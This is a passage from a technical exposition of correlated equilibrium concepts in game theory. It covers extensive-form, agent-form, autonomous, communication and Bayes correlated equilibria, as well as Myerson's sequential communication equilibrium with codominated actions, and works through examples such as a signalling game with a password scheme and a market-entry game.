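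With three signals the payoffs are (3, 7), and with ten they are (2.3, 7.7). As $M$ grows, they approach (2, 8), the payoffs the players would get if the professor could see the student's type. The two types still have no reason to disobey. A student who sends the password is good with probability $M/(M+1)$, so accepting her gives the professor $10M/(M+1)$, which is more than 6 whenever there are at least two signals.

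No EFCE gives the professor more than $8-3/M$. If he accepts good students with probability $g$ and bad ones with probability $b$, his expected payoff is $6+2g-3b$. A bad student could choose a signal at random, which would match the good student's signal with probability $1/M$. This would get her the job with probability at least $g/M$, so $b \geq g/M$ in equilibrium. The professor's payoff is therefore at most $6+(2-3/M)g$, which is highest when $g=1$.

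The password works only because a bad student does not learn which signal she would have been told to send if she were good. If she could open both envelopes, she would copy the good student's signal. The professor could then learn nothing about a student's type from the signal and would go back to refusing everyone.

In the opt-out game, the mediator hides the recommendation for a later move from a player who is still making an earlier one, but here the student moves only once. Her two envelopes are for alternative situations, and she must not read the one for the situation that did not occur. Tossing the coins later would not help if she could then read both envelopes.

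Independent randomisation cannot produce this effect. In a Nash equilibrium, the student can infer nothing about what the professor will do from her plan for her other type, so it makes no difference whether she knows that plan. *The power of mediators* (2025) notes more generally that in Bayesian games, where players have private types, treating each type as a separate player leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but can change the correlated equilibria.

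### One player as several agents

The agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE) extends this treatment to every information set by assigning a separate agent to each. Hugh Zhang describes it equivalently as an equilibrium in which no player gains by disobeying a single recommendation and then following the mediator again.

In the signalling game, the AFCE and the EFCE allow the same outcomes because nobody moves twice in one play. They can differ when a player moves twice, as von Stengel and Forges show with a one-player game. The player chooses Out or In, and if she chooses In, she chooses between the two again. She gets 1 if she chooses In both times and 0 otherwise.

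Suppose the mediator recommends Out at both points. The agent who makes the first choice expects the second agent to choose Out, so she gets 0 whatever she does and has no reason to disobey. The second agent never moves. The plan is therefore an AFCE, even though the player gets 0 when she could get 1.

It is not an EFCE. A player who controls both moves can ignore the first envelope and choose In twice. The only EFCE payoff in this game is 1, the same as the only Nash payoff. The AFCE allows a player to fail to coordinate with her later self, even in a game with no opponents and no uncertainty. This is a strong reason not to use it as a standard of rational play for people who control all their own moves.

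### How the three concepts are nested

Every outcome of a strategic-form correlated equilibrium is also an EFCE outcome, and every EFCE outcome is also an AFCE outcome.

To prove the first inclusion, start with a strategic-form correlated equilibrium $\mu$ and choose an information set $I$, a recommended move $a$ and an alternative plan $t_i$. For each strategy $s_i$ that prescribes $a$ at $I$, a player who knows all of $s_i$ could switch to $s_i^{I,t}$. Since $\mu$ is a strategic-form equilibrium, she does not gain by doing so:

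$$\sum_{s_{-i}}\mu(s_i,s_{-i})\,u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\;\ge\;\sum_{s_{-i}}\mu(s_i,s_{-i})\,u_i\big(s_i^{I,t},s_{-i}\big)$$

The switch affects only plays that pass through $I$, so the contributions of all other plays cancel and $u_i^I$ can replace $u_i$ on both sides. Summing the inequalities over all strategies $s_i$ that prescribe $a$ at $I$ then gives the EFCE inequality.

The converse fails because a sum of inequalities can hold when some of the individual ones do not. For example, the bad student may find X in her envelope. If she knew that the good student's envelope also contained X, she would strictly prefer to obey, since X would give her 6 and Y would give her 0. If she knew that it contained Y, she would strictly prefer to disobey, since X would give her 0 and Y would give her 6. She does not know which it contains, and X and Y each give her 3 on average, so she is willing to obey. An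 EFCE requires only this, while a strategic-form equilibrium requires her to be willing to obey in each case.

For the second inclusion, take an EFCE and put a fixed default move in the envelope at every information set that the player's own recommended moves rule out. This leaves the outcome unchanged, because an obedient player never opens those envelopes. If one agent disobeys at $I$, the same player's later agents find only default moves in their envelopes and follow them. The deviation therefore has the same effect as a plan $t_i$ that makes the disobedient move at $I$ and the default moves afterwards. By the EFCE inequality, no such plan is profitable. Agents who never get to move cannot affect the payoffs, so they impose no conditions.

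The default moves are necessary. Morrill and colleagues call it a misconception that every EFCE, in the usual computer science sense, is an AFCE. Their counterexample is the upgrade game with the two players' favourite events swapped. If the envelopes for play after an upgrade contain the event that both players are supposed to attend, the plan is an EFCE if disobedience ends the advice, but not otherwise. It is not an AFCE, because one agent can buy the upgrade and leave the choice of event to another agent, who follows her own envelope. The inclusion therefore holds for outcomes in either version of the EFCE, and also for distributions over complete strategies if disobedient players keep receiving advice.

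The signalling game shows that the EFCE can allow more outcomes than the strategic-form concept, and the one-player game shows that the AFCE can allow more than the EFCE. All three concepts coincide in a one-shot game with a single information set per player. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one EFCE, because every Nash equilibrium is also a strategic-form correlated equilibrium and therefore an EFCE. Like some Nash equilibria, some EFCEs rest on threats that nobody would carry out.

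### Does the concept have a foundation?

Forges, one of the two people who introduced the EFCE, wrote with Ray in 2024 that, as far as they knew, it "still lacks firm foundations".

A foundation might resemble Aumann's 1987 theorem, which derives correlated equilibrium from rationality and a common prior. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) states the theorem in terms of common knowledge of rationality, which means that all players are rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on.

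The theorem applies to any game in strategic form, so it also covers two of the concepts for game trees. It yields the strategic-form correlated equilibrium when applied to players who choose whole strategies, and the AFCE when applied to agents who each choose one move.

The EFCE does not fit Aumann's model, whether a player chooses a whole strategy or each of her types is a separate agent. Players in that model know what they themselves are choosing, so a student who chooses a whole strategy would know what she would send as either type, and the password would fail. If each type is a separate agent, the bad one need not know what the good one would do, but separate agents cannot plan several moves together, as a deviating player can in an EFCE. A foundation for the EFCE would need a person who does not know the rest of her own plan but can replace all of it once she decides to disobey.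 Von Stengel and Forges asked whether common knowledge of rationality could lead to the EFCE, and left the question open.

In a strategic-form or autonomous correlated equilibrium, outside events that players observe before or during the game, such as the weather, can replace the mediator. But in an EFCE, what a player observes also depends on where she is in the game tree. For example, a good student and a bad student must see different things, and neither may see what the other would have seen.

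The mediator cannot arrange this by asking the student for her type, because a bad student would claim to be good in order to hear the password. Either type could imitate the other, so the professor would have to accept both equally often, and the payoffs would fall back to (0, 6). *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) rejects the agent-form approach for a related reason. The approach assumes a mediator who already knows every player's type, so it does not suit a study of how players can correlate without a mediator. The AFCE and the EFCE coincide in the signalling game, so the objection also applies to the password.

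One defense of the EFCE is that the mediator does not need to know anyone's type if players can open only the envelopes for the information sets they reach. For example, a lecturer could announce the password in a course that only good students attend. Bad students would not hear it, and nobody would have to ask students their type. This makes the EFCE reasonable in some settings. But a game tree specifies only what players learn about earlier moves, not whether they could also read each other's envelopes or those meant for their own other types.

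Hugh Zhang objects instead that the EFCE mediator stops advising players who disobey. He compares it to a navigation app that shuts down after a wrong turn, whereas a real app calculates a new route. He prefers a concept in which the advice continues and remains worth following. His point about real mediators is fair, but it doesn't count against the outcomes that the EFCE allows, because a mediator can achieve the same outcomes while continuing to advise players who disobey.

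One advantage of the EFCE is that it applies to game trees in general. Forges and Ray define the autonomous and communication equilibria for multistage games, in which all players receive their information at the same time in each period and then move simultaneously. A general tree need not have such shared periods, and a player may not know how many moves others have made before her. The EFCE still applies because its envelopes are tied to information sets rather than dates. Unlike the AFCE, it also leaves players in control of all their own later moves.

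Von Stengel and Forges also gave a computational argument for the EFCE. In two-player games without chance moves, a fairly short list of constraints describes all the EFCEs, but there is probably no comparably short list for strategic-form correlated equilibria. Forges and Ray cite the EFCE's computational and learning properties as its main strengths.

The learning results offer a partial substitute for Aumann's theorem. Hugh Zhang gives a procedure in which players repeat a game and adjust their strategies using only their own past strategies and payoffs. Over time, the overall pattern of play approaches a subset of the EFCEs. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or reason about each other's rationality. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, add a mediator who does not know the players' payoffs. The mediator observes how each round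 ends, gives recommendations and makes small payments, and can steer learning players towards the EFCE it prefers while its average payment shrinks to zero.

These results explain how correlated play could develop over many repetitions, but not why rational players who meet once and have no mediator would play an EFCE. This gap matters more to a theorist who wants to use the EFCE to predict how people will play on their own than to someone designing a mediator. If the designer can keep the envelopes shut, obedience is a Nash equilibrium of a well-defined game, and the designer needs no further theorem about what the players know.

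## Mediators that speak at every stage or receive reports

The EFCE mediator can seal its envelopes and leave, but something must keep each envelope shut until the right player reaches the right information set. Forges (1986), *An approach to communication equilibria*, and a 1986 paper by Roger Myerson describe mediators that don't need this safeguard. These mediators send their messages at fixed times and learn about the play only from what the players tell them.

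### Games with stages

Both papers use multistage games, which run for a fixed number of periods $T$. Each period begins with a chance move. Every player $i$ then receives a private signal $s_i^t$, which may carry information about chance moves and the other players' past actions. All players then choose their actions $a_i^t$ at the same time. A player with no decision to make in a period has only one action available. Players forget nothing, and payoffs can depend on the whole record of signals and actions.

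Let $h_i^t$ be everything player $i$ knows when she acts in period $t$. Her strategy consists of $T$ stage rules, and the rule for period $t$ assigns an action to every $h_i^t$ she might hold. The signalling game fits this format with two periods. The student's signal in period 1 is her type, and the professor's signal in period 2 is the X or Y that the student sent.

### A mediator that speaks but does not listen

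Forges and Ray define an autonomous correlation device as one that sends each player a private output at the start of every period. The probabilities of these outputs may depend only on the device's earlier outputs. An autonomous correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with such a device added.

An autonomous mediator does not know what the players know, so it cannot simply replace each signal with a recommended action, as a mediator in a one-shot game can. In the market-entry game, a mediator who has not seen the entrant's costs can instead recommend "enter if your costs are low, and otherwise stay out". The canonical recommendation for period $t$ is therefore a stage rule, which gives an action for every $h_i^t$ the player might hold. Every autonomous equilibrium outcome is also the outcome of an equilibrium in which players receive and obey such rules, and the obedience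 conditions are again linear inequalities.

Since the device ignores the play, it could draw all its outputs before the game and seal them in envelopes marked with dates. Each player would get one envelope per period, whereas the EFCE gives her one per information set. One envelope per period is enough in the opt-out game but not in the signalling game. There, the student's only useful envelope contains a rule such as "X if good, Y if bad", which tells a bad student the signal meant for a good one.

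An autonomous device can announce complete strategies in period 1 and then stay silent, so every strategic-form correlated equilibrium outcome is also an autonomous outcome. Every autonomous outcome is in turn an EFCE outcome. To show this, we split each dated rule into single actions and seal each action in the envelope for its information set. At each information set, a player then sees one action instead of a rule, and she has no new deviations, so the averaging argument that places strategic-form outcomes among the EFCE outcomes applies here too.

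### A mediator that listens

Suppose chance tosses a fair coin that only player 1 sees. Player 1 has no move, player 2 bets on heads or tails, and both get 1 if the bet is right and 0 otherwise. Neither an autonomous device nor the sealed envelopes of an EFCE can help them, because the signals are independent of the coin, so each player's expected payoff is 1/2. If player 1 can report the result to a mediator who then advises player 2, both can get 1.

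A communication device allows this. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, divide each period into four steps:

1. Each player observes her signal.
2. She sends a private report to the mediator.
3. The mediator sends her a private message, which may depend on all the reports so far, from every player, and on its own earlier messages.
4. She acts.

A communication equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players can send reports to a mediator and receive messages from it. In its canonical form, players report their information and the mediator replies to each with a single recommended action. The mediator does not need to send a rule that maps information to actions, because the player has already reported what she knows. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, each player reports her latest signal and her previous action. She is honest if both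 reports are true, and obedient if she plays the recommended action.

With one period the equilibrium condition is short enough to write out. Let $p(s_{-i}\mid s_i)$ be what player $i$ believes about the others' signals, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the mediator recommends the combination $a$ after the reports $s$. For every true signal $s_i$, every possible report $r_i$ and every function $\delta$ from recommended actions to actions,

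$$\sum_{s_{-i},a} p(s_{-i}\mid s_i)\,\pi(a\mid s_i,s_{-i})\,u_i(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s_{-i},a} p(s_{-i}\mid s_i)\,\pi(a\mid r_i,s_{-i})\,u_i\big(\delta(a_i),a_{-i},s\big)$$

The condition rules out gains from disobedience alone when $r_i=s_i$, and from lying alone when $\delta$ is the identity. It must also rule out gains from combining the two. With several periods, a deviation is a complete plan of lies and disobedience, and each step can depend on what the mediator has said so far.

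A game in Makris and Renou's *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (2021) shows why the combination matters. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom in the first period. Player 2 chooses Left or Right in the second, without seeing Player 1's choice.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the mediator recommends Top to player 1, asks her afterwards what she played, and then recommends Left to player 2 if player 1 answers "Top" and Right if she answers "Bottom". If player 1 obeys and reports honestly, she gets 2. If she plays Bottom and admits it, she gets 1. If she plays Top and claims to have played Bottom, she gets 0. But if she plays Bottom and claims to have played Top, she gets 3.

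Whatever the mediator does with her reports, player 1 can play Bottom, report Top, and get 1 more than if she had actually played Top. She therefore never plays Top in a communication equilibrium. Player 2 responds to Bottom with Right, and both get 1.

### Why a richer language adds nothing

Forges showed in 1986 that any outcome players can reach in Nash equilibrium with some communication device is also the outcome of a canonical equilibrium, in which they report honestly and follow the mediator's recommendations. This is the revelation principle for multistage games. It implies that vaguer questions, coded answers or hints do not let the mediator achieve any more Nash equilibrium outcomes. Sugaya and Wolitzky call her proof "convincing but informal" and supply a formal one, which uses the idea of a personal mediator.

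In any Nash equilibrium of a game with a communication device, each player could delegate her strategy to an imaginary assistant that she programs herself. She tells the assistant her signal and her last action. The assistant sends the central mediator the report her strategy calls for, receives the reply, and tells her which action the strategy prescribes. She has no reason to lie to the assistant or ignore it, because she could get the same result by changing the program, and no change to her equilibrium strategy benefits her.

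Next, we lock all the programs and merge the assistants with the central mediator, creating a single mediator that receives the players' information and recommends actions. If everyone is honest and obedient, play unfolds as it did before. A player can still lie or disobey, but she could have achieved the same result by reprogramming her assistant, and no reprogramming was profitable in the original equilibrium.

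To find every outcome that communication can support, one therefore needs to check only honesty and obedience, which amount to a finite list of linear inequalities. (The principle can fail when players must also behave rationally after events that equilibrium play rules out.)

An autonomous mediator is a communication mediator that ignores the players' reports, so every autonomous correlated equilibrium outcome is also a communication equilibrium outcome. The coin-guessing game shows that the converse is false.

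### Envelopes against reports

The EFCE does not fit into this chain. Its outcomes include some that no communication equilibrium can reach, such as the password scheme in the signalling game, but exclude some that a communication equilibrium can reach, such as the correct bet on the coin.

Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, distinguish an EFCE from a communication equilibrium by what a player can learn when she is considering disobeying. In an EFCE, she learns the recommendation for the information set she has reached. In a communication equilibrium, she can ask about a different information set, as long as the question is consistent with her earlier reports. A mediator who relied on the student's reports therefore could not keep the password from a bad student.

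A mediator that receives reports can pass information from one player to another. The EFCE mediator draws a strategy for each player before play begins, so its advice to player 2 cannot depend on a coin flip that only player 1 has seen.

Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, classify EFCE and communication equilibrium by whether players can lie to the mediator and what the mediator remembers. In an EFCE, players can stay silent but cannot lie, and the mediator advises each player without remembering what the others told it. In a communication equilibrium, players can lie, and the mediator remembers everything.

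A mediator with both advantages gives what they call a full-certification equilibrium. In the signalling game, this mediator lets the professor hire exactly the good students. A good student proves her type, and the mediator remembers this and recommends "accept". It recommends "refuse" for anyone who is bad or says nothing. The expected payoffs are (2, 8), which the password scheme only approaches as the number of signals grows.

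Zhang and Sandholm argue that many proposed applications of correlated equilibria call for a mediator with a memory. One of their examples is a ridesharing company that coordinates its drivers. Such a company is unlikely to forget what one driver told it when it advises the next. The argument seems right for mediators that are actual organisations. It is weaker where the "mediator" is only a name for outside events that the players observe, such as the weather, because these events cannot receive reports.

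### Games in which listening does not help

The differences between these mediators come from private information, so they shrink when players have little of it. In a stochastic game, the current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. In the version considered here, everyone sees the states and all past actions.

Solan (2001), in *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games*, lets the mediator's signals depend on past play, the messages it has received and the signals it has sent. Solan proves that the equilibrium payoffs are still the same as with an autonomous device. An earlier version, Solan (2000), *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, concludes that letting players communicate with the device or with each other cannot enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs.

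Roughly, the reason is that the players have nothing to report, because everybody has seen the same states and actions. The only other thing a mediator who watches the play knows is whether each player followed her private recommendation. An autonomous device can make up for lacking this information by announcing in each period what it recommended to everyone in the period before. The players can then compare the announcement with the actions they saw and punish anyone who disobeyed, which they always have time to do in a game without a last period.

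*Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves that every stochastic game with finitely many players has an autonomous correlated equilibrium payoff.

*Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* considers devices that send outputs in every period but accept reports only before each of the first $r$ periods. With $r=0$ the device is autonomous, and with no limit on $r$ it is a full communication device. Several of the resulting equilibrium concepts give the same payoffs in the repeated games that the paper studies, so allowing more reports does not always change the equilibrium payoffs.

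In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games*, Heller, Solan and Tomala consider games in which all players have the same information at every point. If there are at least three players, they can reach every communication equilibrium payoff without a device, by talking among themselves.

### The mediator who knows everything

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced the Bayes correlated equilibrium in 2016 for one-shot games, with a mediator who knows every chance move and signal. In the multistage version, the mediator also sees every action. In each period it privately recommends an action to each player, based on all the chance moves, signals and actions so far and on its own earlier recommendations. The mediator's plan is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if following the recommendations is a Nash equilibrium. The definition has no honesty condition because the mediator already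 knows the players' signals and doesn't ask for reports.

This changes the game in which player 1 could secretly play Bottom. In *Information design in multistage games*, the mediator recommends Top or Bottom to player 1 with equal probability, observes her action, and then recommends Left to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and Right if she did not.

If player 1 hears "Top", she gets 2 by obeying. If she played Bottom instead, the mediator would now tell player 2 to play Right, and she would get 1. If she hears "Bottom", she gets 3 by obeying and 0 otherwise. When player 2 hears "Left", he knows only that player 1 obeyed, so he considers Top and Bottom equally likely. Left gives him (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and Right gives him 1, so he is willing to play Left. The mediator never recommends Right in equilibrium, but if it did, obeying would be optimal for player 2 as long as he then thought Bottom at least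 as likely as Top.

The expected payoffs are (5/2, 1), compared with (1, 1) in every communication equilibrium. Player 1 cannot get more than 5/2, whatever information she and player 2 have, because player 2 can secure 1 by playing Right, and any mixture of outcomes that gives him at least 1 gives her at most 5/2.

Makris and Renou describe all the Bayes correlated equilibria of this game with three inequalities. Let $\mu$ be the distribution over outcomes, with actions shortened to their initials. Player 2 obeys "Left" only if $\mu(T,L)\ge\mu(B,L)$, and he obeys "Right" only if $\mu(B,R)\ge\mu(T,R)$. Player 1 can guarantee herself a payoff of at least 1 by playing Bottom, so she obeys "Top" only if $\mu(T,L)\ge\mu(T,R)$. She always obeys "Bottom" if the mediator responds to disobedience by recommending "Right" to player 2.

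The order of moves matters here. If player 2 moves first and player 1 second, with neither seeing the other's choice, the payoff table is the same, but player 1 can no longer be punished for her choice because player 2 has already moved. She therefore plays Bottom whatever she is told, player 2 plays Right, and (1, 1) is the only Bayes correlated equilibrium payoff. Swapping two moves that players make without seeing each other's choices is one of the changes considered harmless under the classical equivalence results.

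An all-knowing mediator who recommended complete strategies at the start would also be too weak, since it could not react to what player 1 does. *Information design in multistage games* states that recommending complete strategies at the start loses nothing if chance makes all its moves at the beginning and players see all past actions. That statement needs a further restriction, because the opt-out game meets both conditions and late advice still doubles what player 2 can get.

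The table below gives the highest expected payoff that one player can reach under each concept in the four small games. Which concepts give different payoffs varies from game to game.

| Game and player | Strategic-form | Autonomous | EFCE | Communication | Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out game, player 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Signalling game with two signals, professor | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 8 |
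| Coin-guessing game, either player | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden choice of Top or Bottom, player 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

### Reading the mediator as a metaphor

Almost no real mediator could know this much, but the main theorem of *Information design in multistage games* shows why Bayes correlated equilibrium is still useful. An expansion of the original game, or base game, is the same game with additional private signals, which may depend on anything that has happened so far. The theorem states that the Bayes correlated equilibrium outcomes of the base game are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Nash equilibrium of some expansion.

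One direction of the proof treats the recommendations as extra signals. The other starts with an expansion and adds a dummy player who sees everything, has no stake in the game and reports to a mediator, which then generates the extra signals. By the revelation principle, this can be turned into an arrangement where players report honestly and the mediator recommends actions. The mediator then knows everything the dummy player saw.

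The additional signals must be pure information. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 and then wins with probability 1/2 after choosing 0 and 1/6 after choosing 1. No Bayes correlated equilibrium of this game gives her more than 1/2. Now suppose she sees a fair coin before she chooses. After heads, 0 always wins and 1 always loses. After tails, 0 always loses and 1 wins with probability 1/3. Averaged over the coin, each choice wins as often as before, but she can now win with probability (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 by choosing 0 after heads and 1 after tails. The coin helps to determine whether she wins, rather than telling her about something that has already happened, so adding it changes the game.

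By the theorem, the mediator need not be an actual adviser. In the game with the hidden choice, the word can stand for a coin and a light. Player 1 privately sees the result of tossing a fair coin marked "Top" and "Bottom", and player 2 sees a light that comes on only if player 1's move matches the coin. If player 1 follows the coin and player 2 plays Left when the light is on and Right when it is off, the payoffs are again (5/2, 1).

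This reading suits an analyst who knows the rules of a game but not what the players know. Makris and Renou's example is a central bank that lends to financial institutions through weekly auctions. Regulations specify the auction format, but an outsider can only guess at what the bidders have learned about each other. The auction's Bayes correlated equilibria give every outcome that could occur in equilibrium under some information the bidders might have, so the analyst can make predictions without guessing what they know.

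Forges and Ray note that the communication mediator instead has an active role by definition. The metaphor can mislead someone who wants to set up a real mediator. The payoff (5/2, 1) is a Bayes correlated equilibrium payoff because some pattern of information would support it, but a mediator who had to ask player 1 what she did could never bring it about.

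## Sequential rationality with a mediator: which recommendations are credible after a deviation

The market-entry game can be simplified by leaving out the entrant's hidden costs. The payoffs are otherwise the same as before:

| Course of play | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 3 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

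Suppose the mediator seals "stay out" in the entrant's envelope and "fight" in the incumbent's. This plan is an EFCE. The entrant gets 0 by obeying and would get −1 by entering. The incumbent never opens its envelope if the entrant obeys, so both sides of its obedience inequality are zero. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. An entrant who understands this has no reason to stay out.

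In a communication equilibrium, an incredible threat can also depend on a combination of reports that honest players never send. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, give an example in which each player has two possible types, say a red or a black card. The players never both hold black, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Player 1 chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and player 2 has nothing to do except report his card. Player 1's payoff comes first:

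| Player 1's card, player 2's card | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Red, black | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Black, red | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 would like to play *a*, *c* and *b* respectively in these three cases, because she then always gets 1. When her card is red, she needs to know player 2's card to do this. If player 2's card is red, he is tempted to claim it is black, because she would then play *c* instead of *a* and his payoff would rise from 0 to 2.

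The mediator can deter player 2 from reporting red as black by recommending *a* to player 1 whenever both players report black. If player 2 holds red and reports it honestly, he gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 1/2. If he claims black, he gets 2 when player 1 holds red and −1 when she holds black, which also averages 1/2. Honesty is therefore a best response, and the plan is a communication equilibrium.

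But a player 1 who holds black knows that player 2 holds red. She gets −1 from *a* and 1 from *b*, so she would ignore the recommendation. Player 2 would then average 1.5 by lying, so the plan fails. Gerardi and Myerson show that no other system of messages can replace it. If player 1 must act rationally after every message, the players can achieve no more with communication than without it, and her expected payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

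### What a mediator adds to the problem

Without a mediator, the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium must come from small, independent mistakes by the players. A mediator's messages allow many more beliefs.

For example, suppose player 3 sees that players 1 and 2 have each unexpectedly chosen one of two actions, L or R, but does not see which one each chose. If their mistakes are independent and he considers L and R equally likely for each, he must assign probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations. With a mediator, he can believe that the two choices match, because the mediator may have mistakenly recommended L to both or R to both.

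This belief requires a mediator that can make mistakes. Otherwise, player 3 must attribute anything unexpected to the players. The definition therefore has to specify whether the mediator can make mistakes and what happens when it sends a recommendation by mistake, since an obedient player is supposed to follow that recommendation.

### Myerson's sequential communication equilibrium

Roger Myerson's 1986 definition applies to multistage games in which players report to the mediator in every period. As in a canonical communication equilibrium, players report honestly and obey its recommendations. The definition also determines what the mediator can tell players and what players believe when something unexpected happens.

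A *mediation range* lists the recommendations a player could receive after each record of her exchanges with the mediator, including recommendations sent by mistake. Players must be willing to obey every recommendation on the list, so it has to exclude any that nobody would follow.

A *conditional probability system* supplies the beliefs, including those that Bayes' rule leaves open. It assigns a probability $\mu(X\mid Y)$ to $X$ given any non-empty event $Y$, even one with probability zero. These probabilities must fit together, so that whenever $X$ is part of $Y$ and $Y$ is part of $Z$,

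$$\mu(X\mid Y)\,\mu(Y\mid Z)=\mu(X\mid Z).$$

Myerson proved that conditional probability systems are exactly the limits of ordinary conditional probabilities computed from distributions that give every outcome positive probability. For example, suppose a high-cost firm enters with probability $\varepsilon$ and a low-cost firm with probability $\varepsilon^2$. In the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, entry has probability zero, but the probability of high costs given entry is one.

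The system covers both the players' behaviour and the mediator's plan, which is a complete rule for turning reports into recommendations. After a surprise, a player may conclude that the mediator chose a different plan, that someone disobeyed, or both, but never that someone else lied to the mediator. Myerson argued that ruling out lies loses no generality, because a mediator who hears the truth can make the same recommendations as if the player had lied. Whatever has happened so far, the player expects the others to be honest and obedient from then on.

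A *sequential communication equilibrium* consists of a mediator's plan, a mediation range and a conditional probability system. Every player who has not lied to the mediator must find honesty and obedience optimal after every history that the range allows. The definition does not cover what a player does after lying.

### Codominated actions

The range of recommendations must exclude dominated actions, since no belief can justify them, but it must also exclude some actions that are not dominated.

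Suppose that after an unexpected event, two players simultaneously choose Heads, Tails or Pass. A player who passes gets 1, whatever the other does. If both bet, by choosing Heads or Tails, player 1 wins when their choices match and player 2 wins when they differ. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets −2. A player who bets while the other passes gets 0.

No bet is dominated. Heads, for example, gives player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 2 also plays Heads. But no mediator can persuade anyone to bet. A player obeys a recommendation to bet only if she expects at least 1 from it. When both players bet, their payoffs sum to zero, and a player who bets alone gets 0. Players who bet therefore get 0 on average, so at least one of them would rather pass. The four bets are *codominated* as a group.

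The general definition for a single round uses a distribution $\pi(t,a)$ over the players' types $t$ and recommended actions $a$. Let $B$ be a collection of actions, with $B_i(t_i)$ the actions in it for type $t_i$ of player $i$. Suppose that players obey every recommendation in $B$. Then for every player $i$, type $t_i$, action $a_i$ in $B_i(t_i)$ and alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{t_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\pi(t,a)\,\big(u_i(t,a)-u_i(t,a_{-i},b_i)\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

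The collection is codominated if every $\pi$ that satisfies these inequalities gives it probability zero. In Gerardi and Myerson's equivalent test, the collection is codominated if some non-negative weights on the inequalities make the weighted gains from obeying sum to a negative number whenever anyone receives a recommendation in $B$. In the betting example, a weight of 1 on each switch from a bet to Pass makes the sum −2 when both players bet and −1 when only one does.

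The union of two codominated collections is also codominated, so there is always a largest one. An action is codominated if it belongs to this largest collection.

In a game with several periods, we find the codominated actions in the last period first and then work backwards. At each step, players presume that nobody will take a codominated action later. Suppose the entrant gets another move if the incumbent fights. It can stay, with payoffs (−1, −1), or withdraw, with payoffs (−2, 2). The incumbent would gain from fighting if the entrant then withdrew. But the entrant prefers to stay, so withdrawing is codominated. The incumbent therefore presumes that the entrant will stay, which makes fighting codominated too.

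Players need not assume that others avoided codominated actions in the past. Under Myerson's concept, player 2 in the opt-out game may treat player 1's unexpected entry as a mistake and expect Top, which makes the recommendation to play Right credible. Right is not codominated, because Top and Right form a Nash equilibrium of the second stage. The threat of Right can therefore keep player 1 out.

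### Myerson's theorem

The main theorem of Myerson's paper characterizes the outcomes of sequential communication equilibria without requiring beliefs to be constructed. An outcome arises in such an equilibrium if and only if it arises in an honest, obedient Nash equilibrium in which the mediator never recommends a codominated action, even after events that should not occur in equilibrium.

Sugaya and Wolitzky turn the theorem into a procedure that finds the codominated actions, deletes them from the game tree, and then finds the communication equilibria of the smaller game. Checking for profitable deviations in the smaller game is enough, because a player who can gain by deviating can also gain without using a codominated action. The remaining conditions are linear inequalities, so the equilibrium outcomes again form a convex polytope.

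To prove that avoiding codominated actions is enough, Myerson constructs a background equilibrium in which the mediator recommends, with positive probability, every action that is not codominated. The mediator almost always follows the original plan but occasionally switches to the background plan, where mistakes are much more common. A player who sees something the original plan rules out concludes that the background plan is in use, and she is willing to obey it. The probability of switching then shrinks to zero, which leaves the original outcome unchanged.

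In the simple entry game, fighting is codominated. Once we delete it, the incumbent always accommodates, and the entrant gets 1 by entering and 0 by staying out. Entry with payoffs (1, 1) is therefore the only sequential communication equilibrium outcome, which rules out the EFCE outcome (0, 3).

The threat to fight can become credible again if the incumbent doesn't know the entrant's costs. If fighting a high-cost entrant gives the incumbent a payoff of 2, a strong enough belief that the entrant's costs are high justifies fighting. In that case fighting is not codominated, and the mediator can keep both types of entrant out of the market.

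### A punishment that needs a free pass

Myerson's restrictions on beliefs are looser than those of sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson require beliefs to come from mistakes in the players' strategies, and a strategy cannot depend on something the player does not know. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that some of Myerson's probability systems arise only if a player takes different actions at two points in the same information set, even though she cannot tell them apart.

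Myerson left open whether this difference affects the outcomes. Sugaya and Wolitzky resolve the question with a three-period example in which the mediator also moves.

1. Player 1 chooses A, B or C.
2. Player 1 privately sees a signal, *n* or *p*, each with probability 1/2. The mediator then chooses A or B.
3. The mediator and player 2 learn whether the mediator's move differs from player 1's. Player 2 then decides whether to punish player 1.

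Player 1 gets 1 if the two moves differ, loses 1 if player 2 punishes her, and loses 3 if she played C, so she would never choose C on purpose. Player 2 loses 1 if he punishes her when she has not both played C and seen *p*, and gets 0 otherwise. He is willing to punish only if he is certain that she did both.

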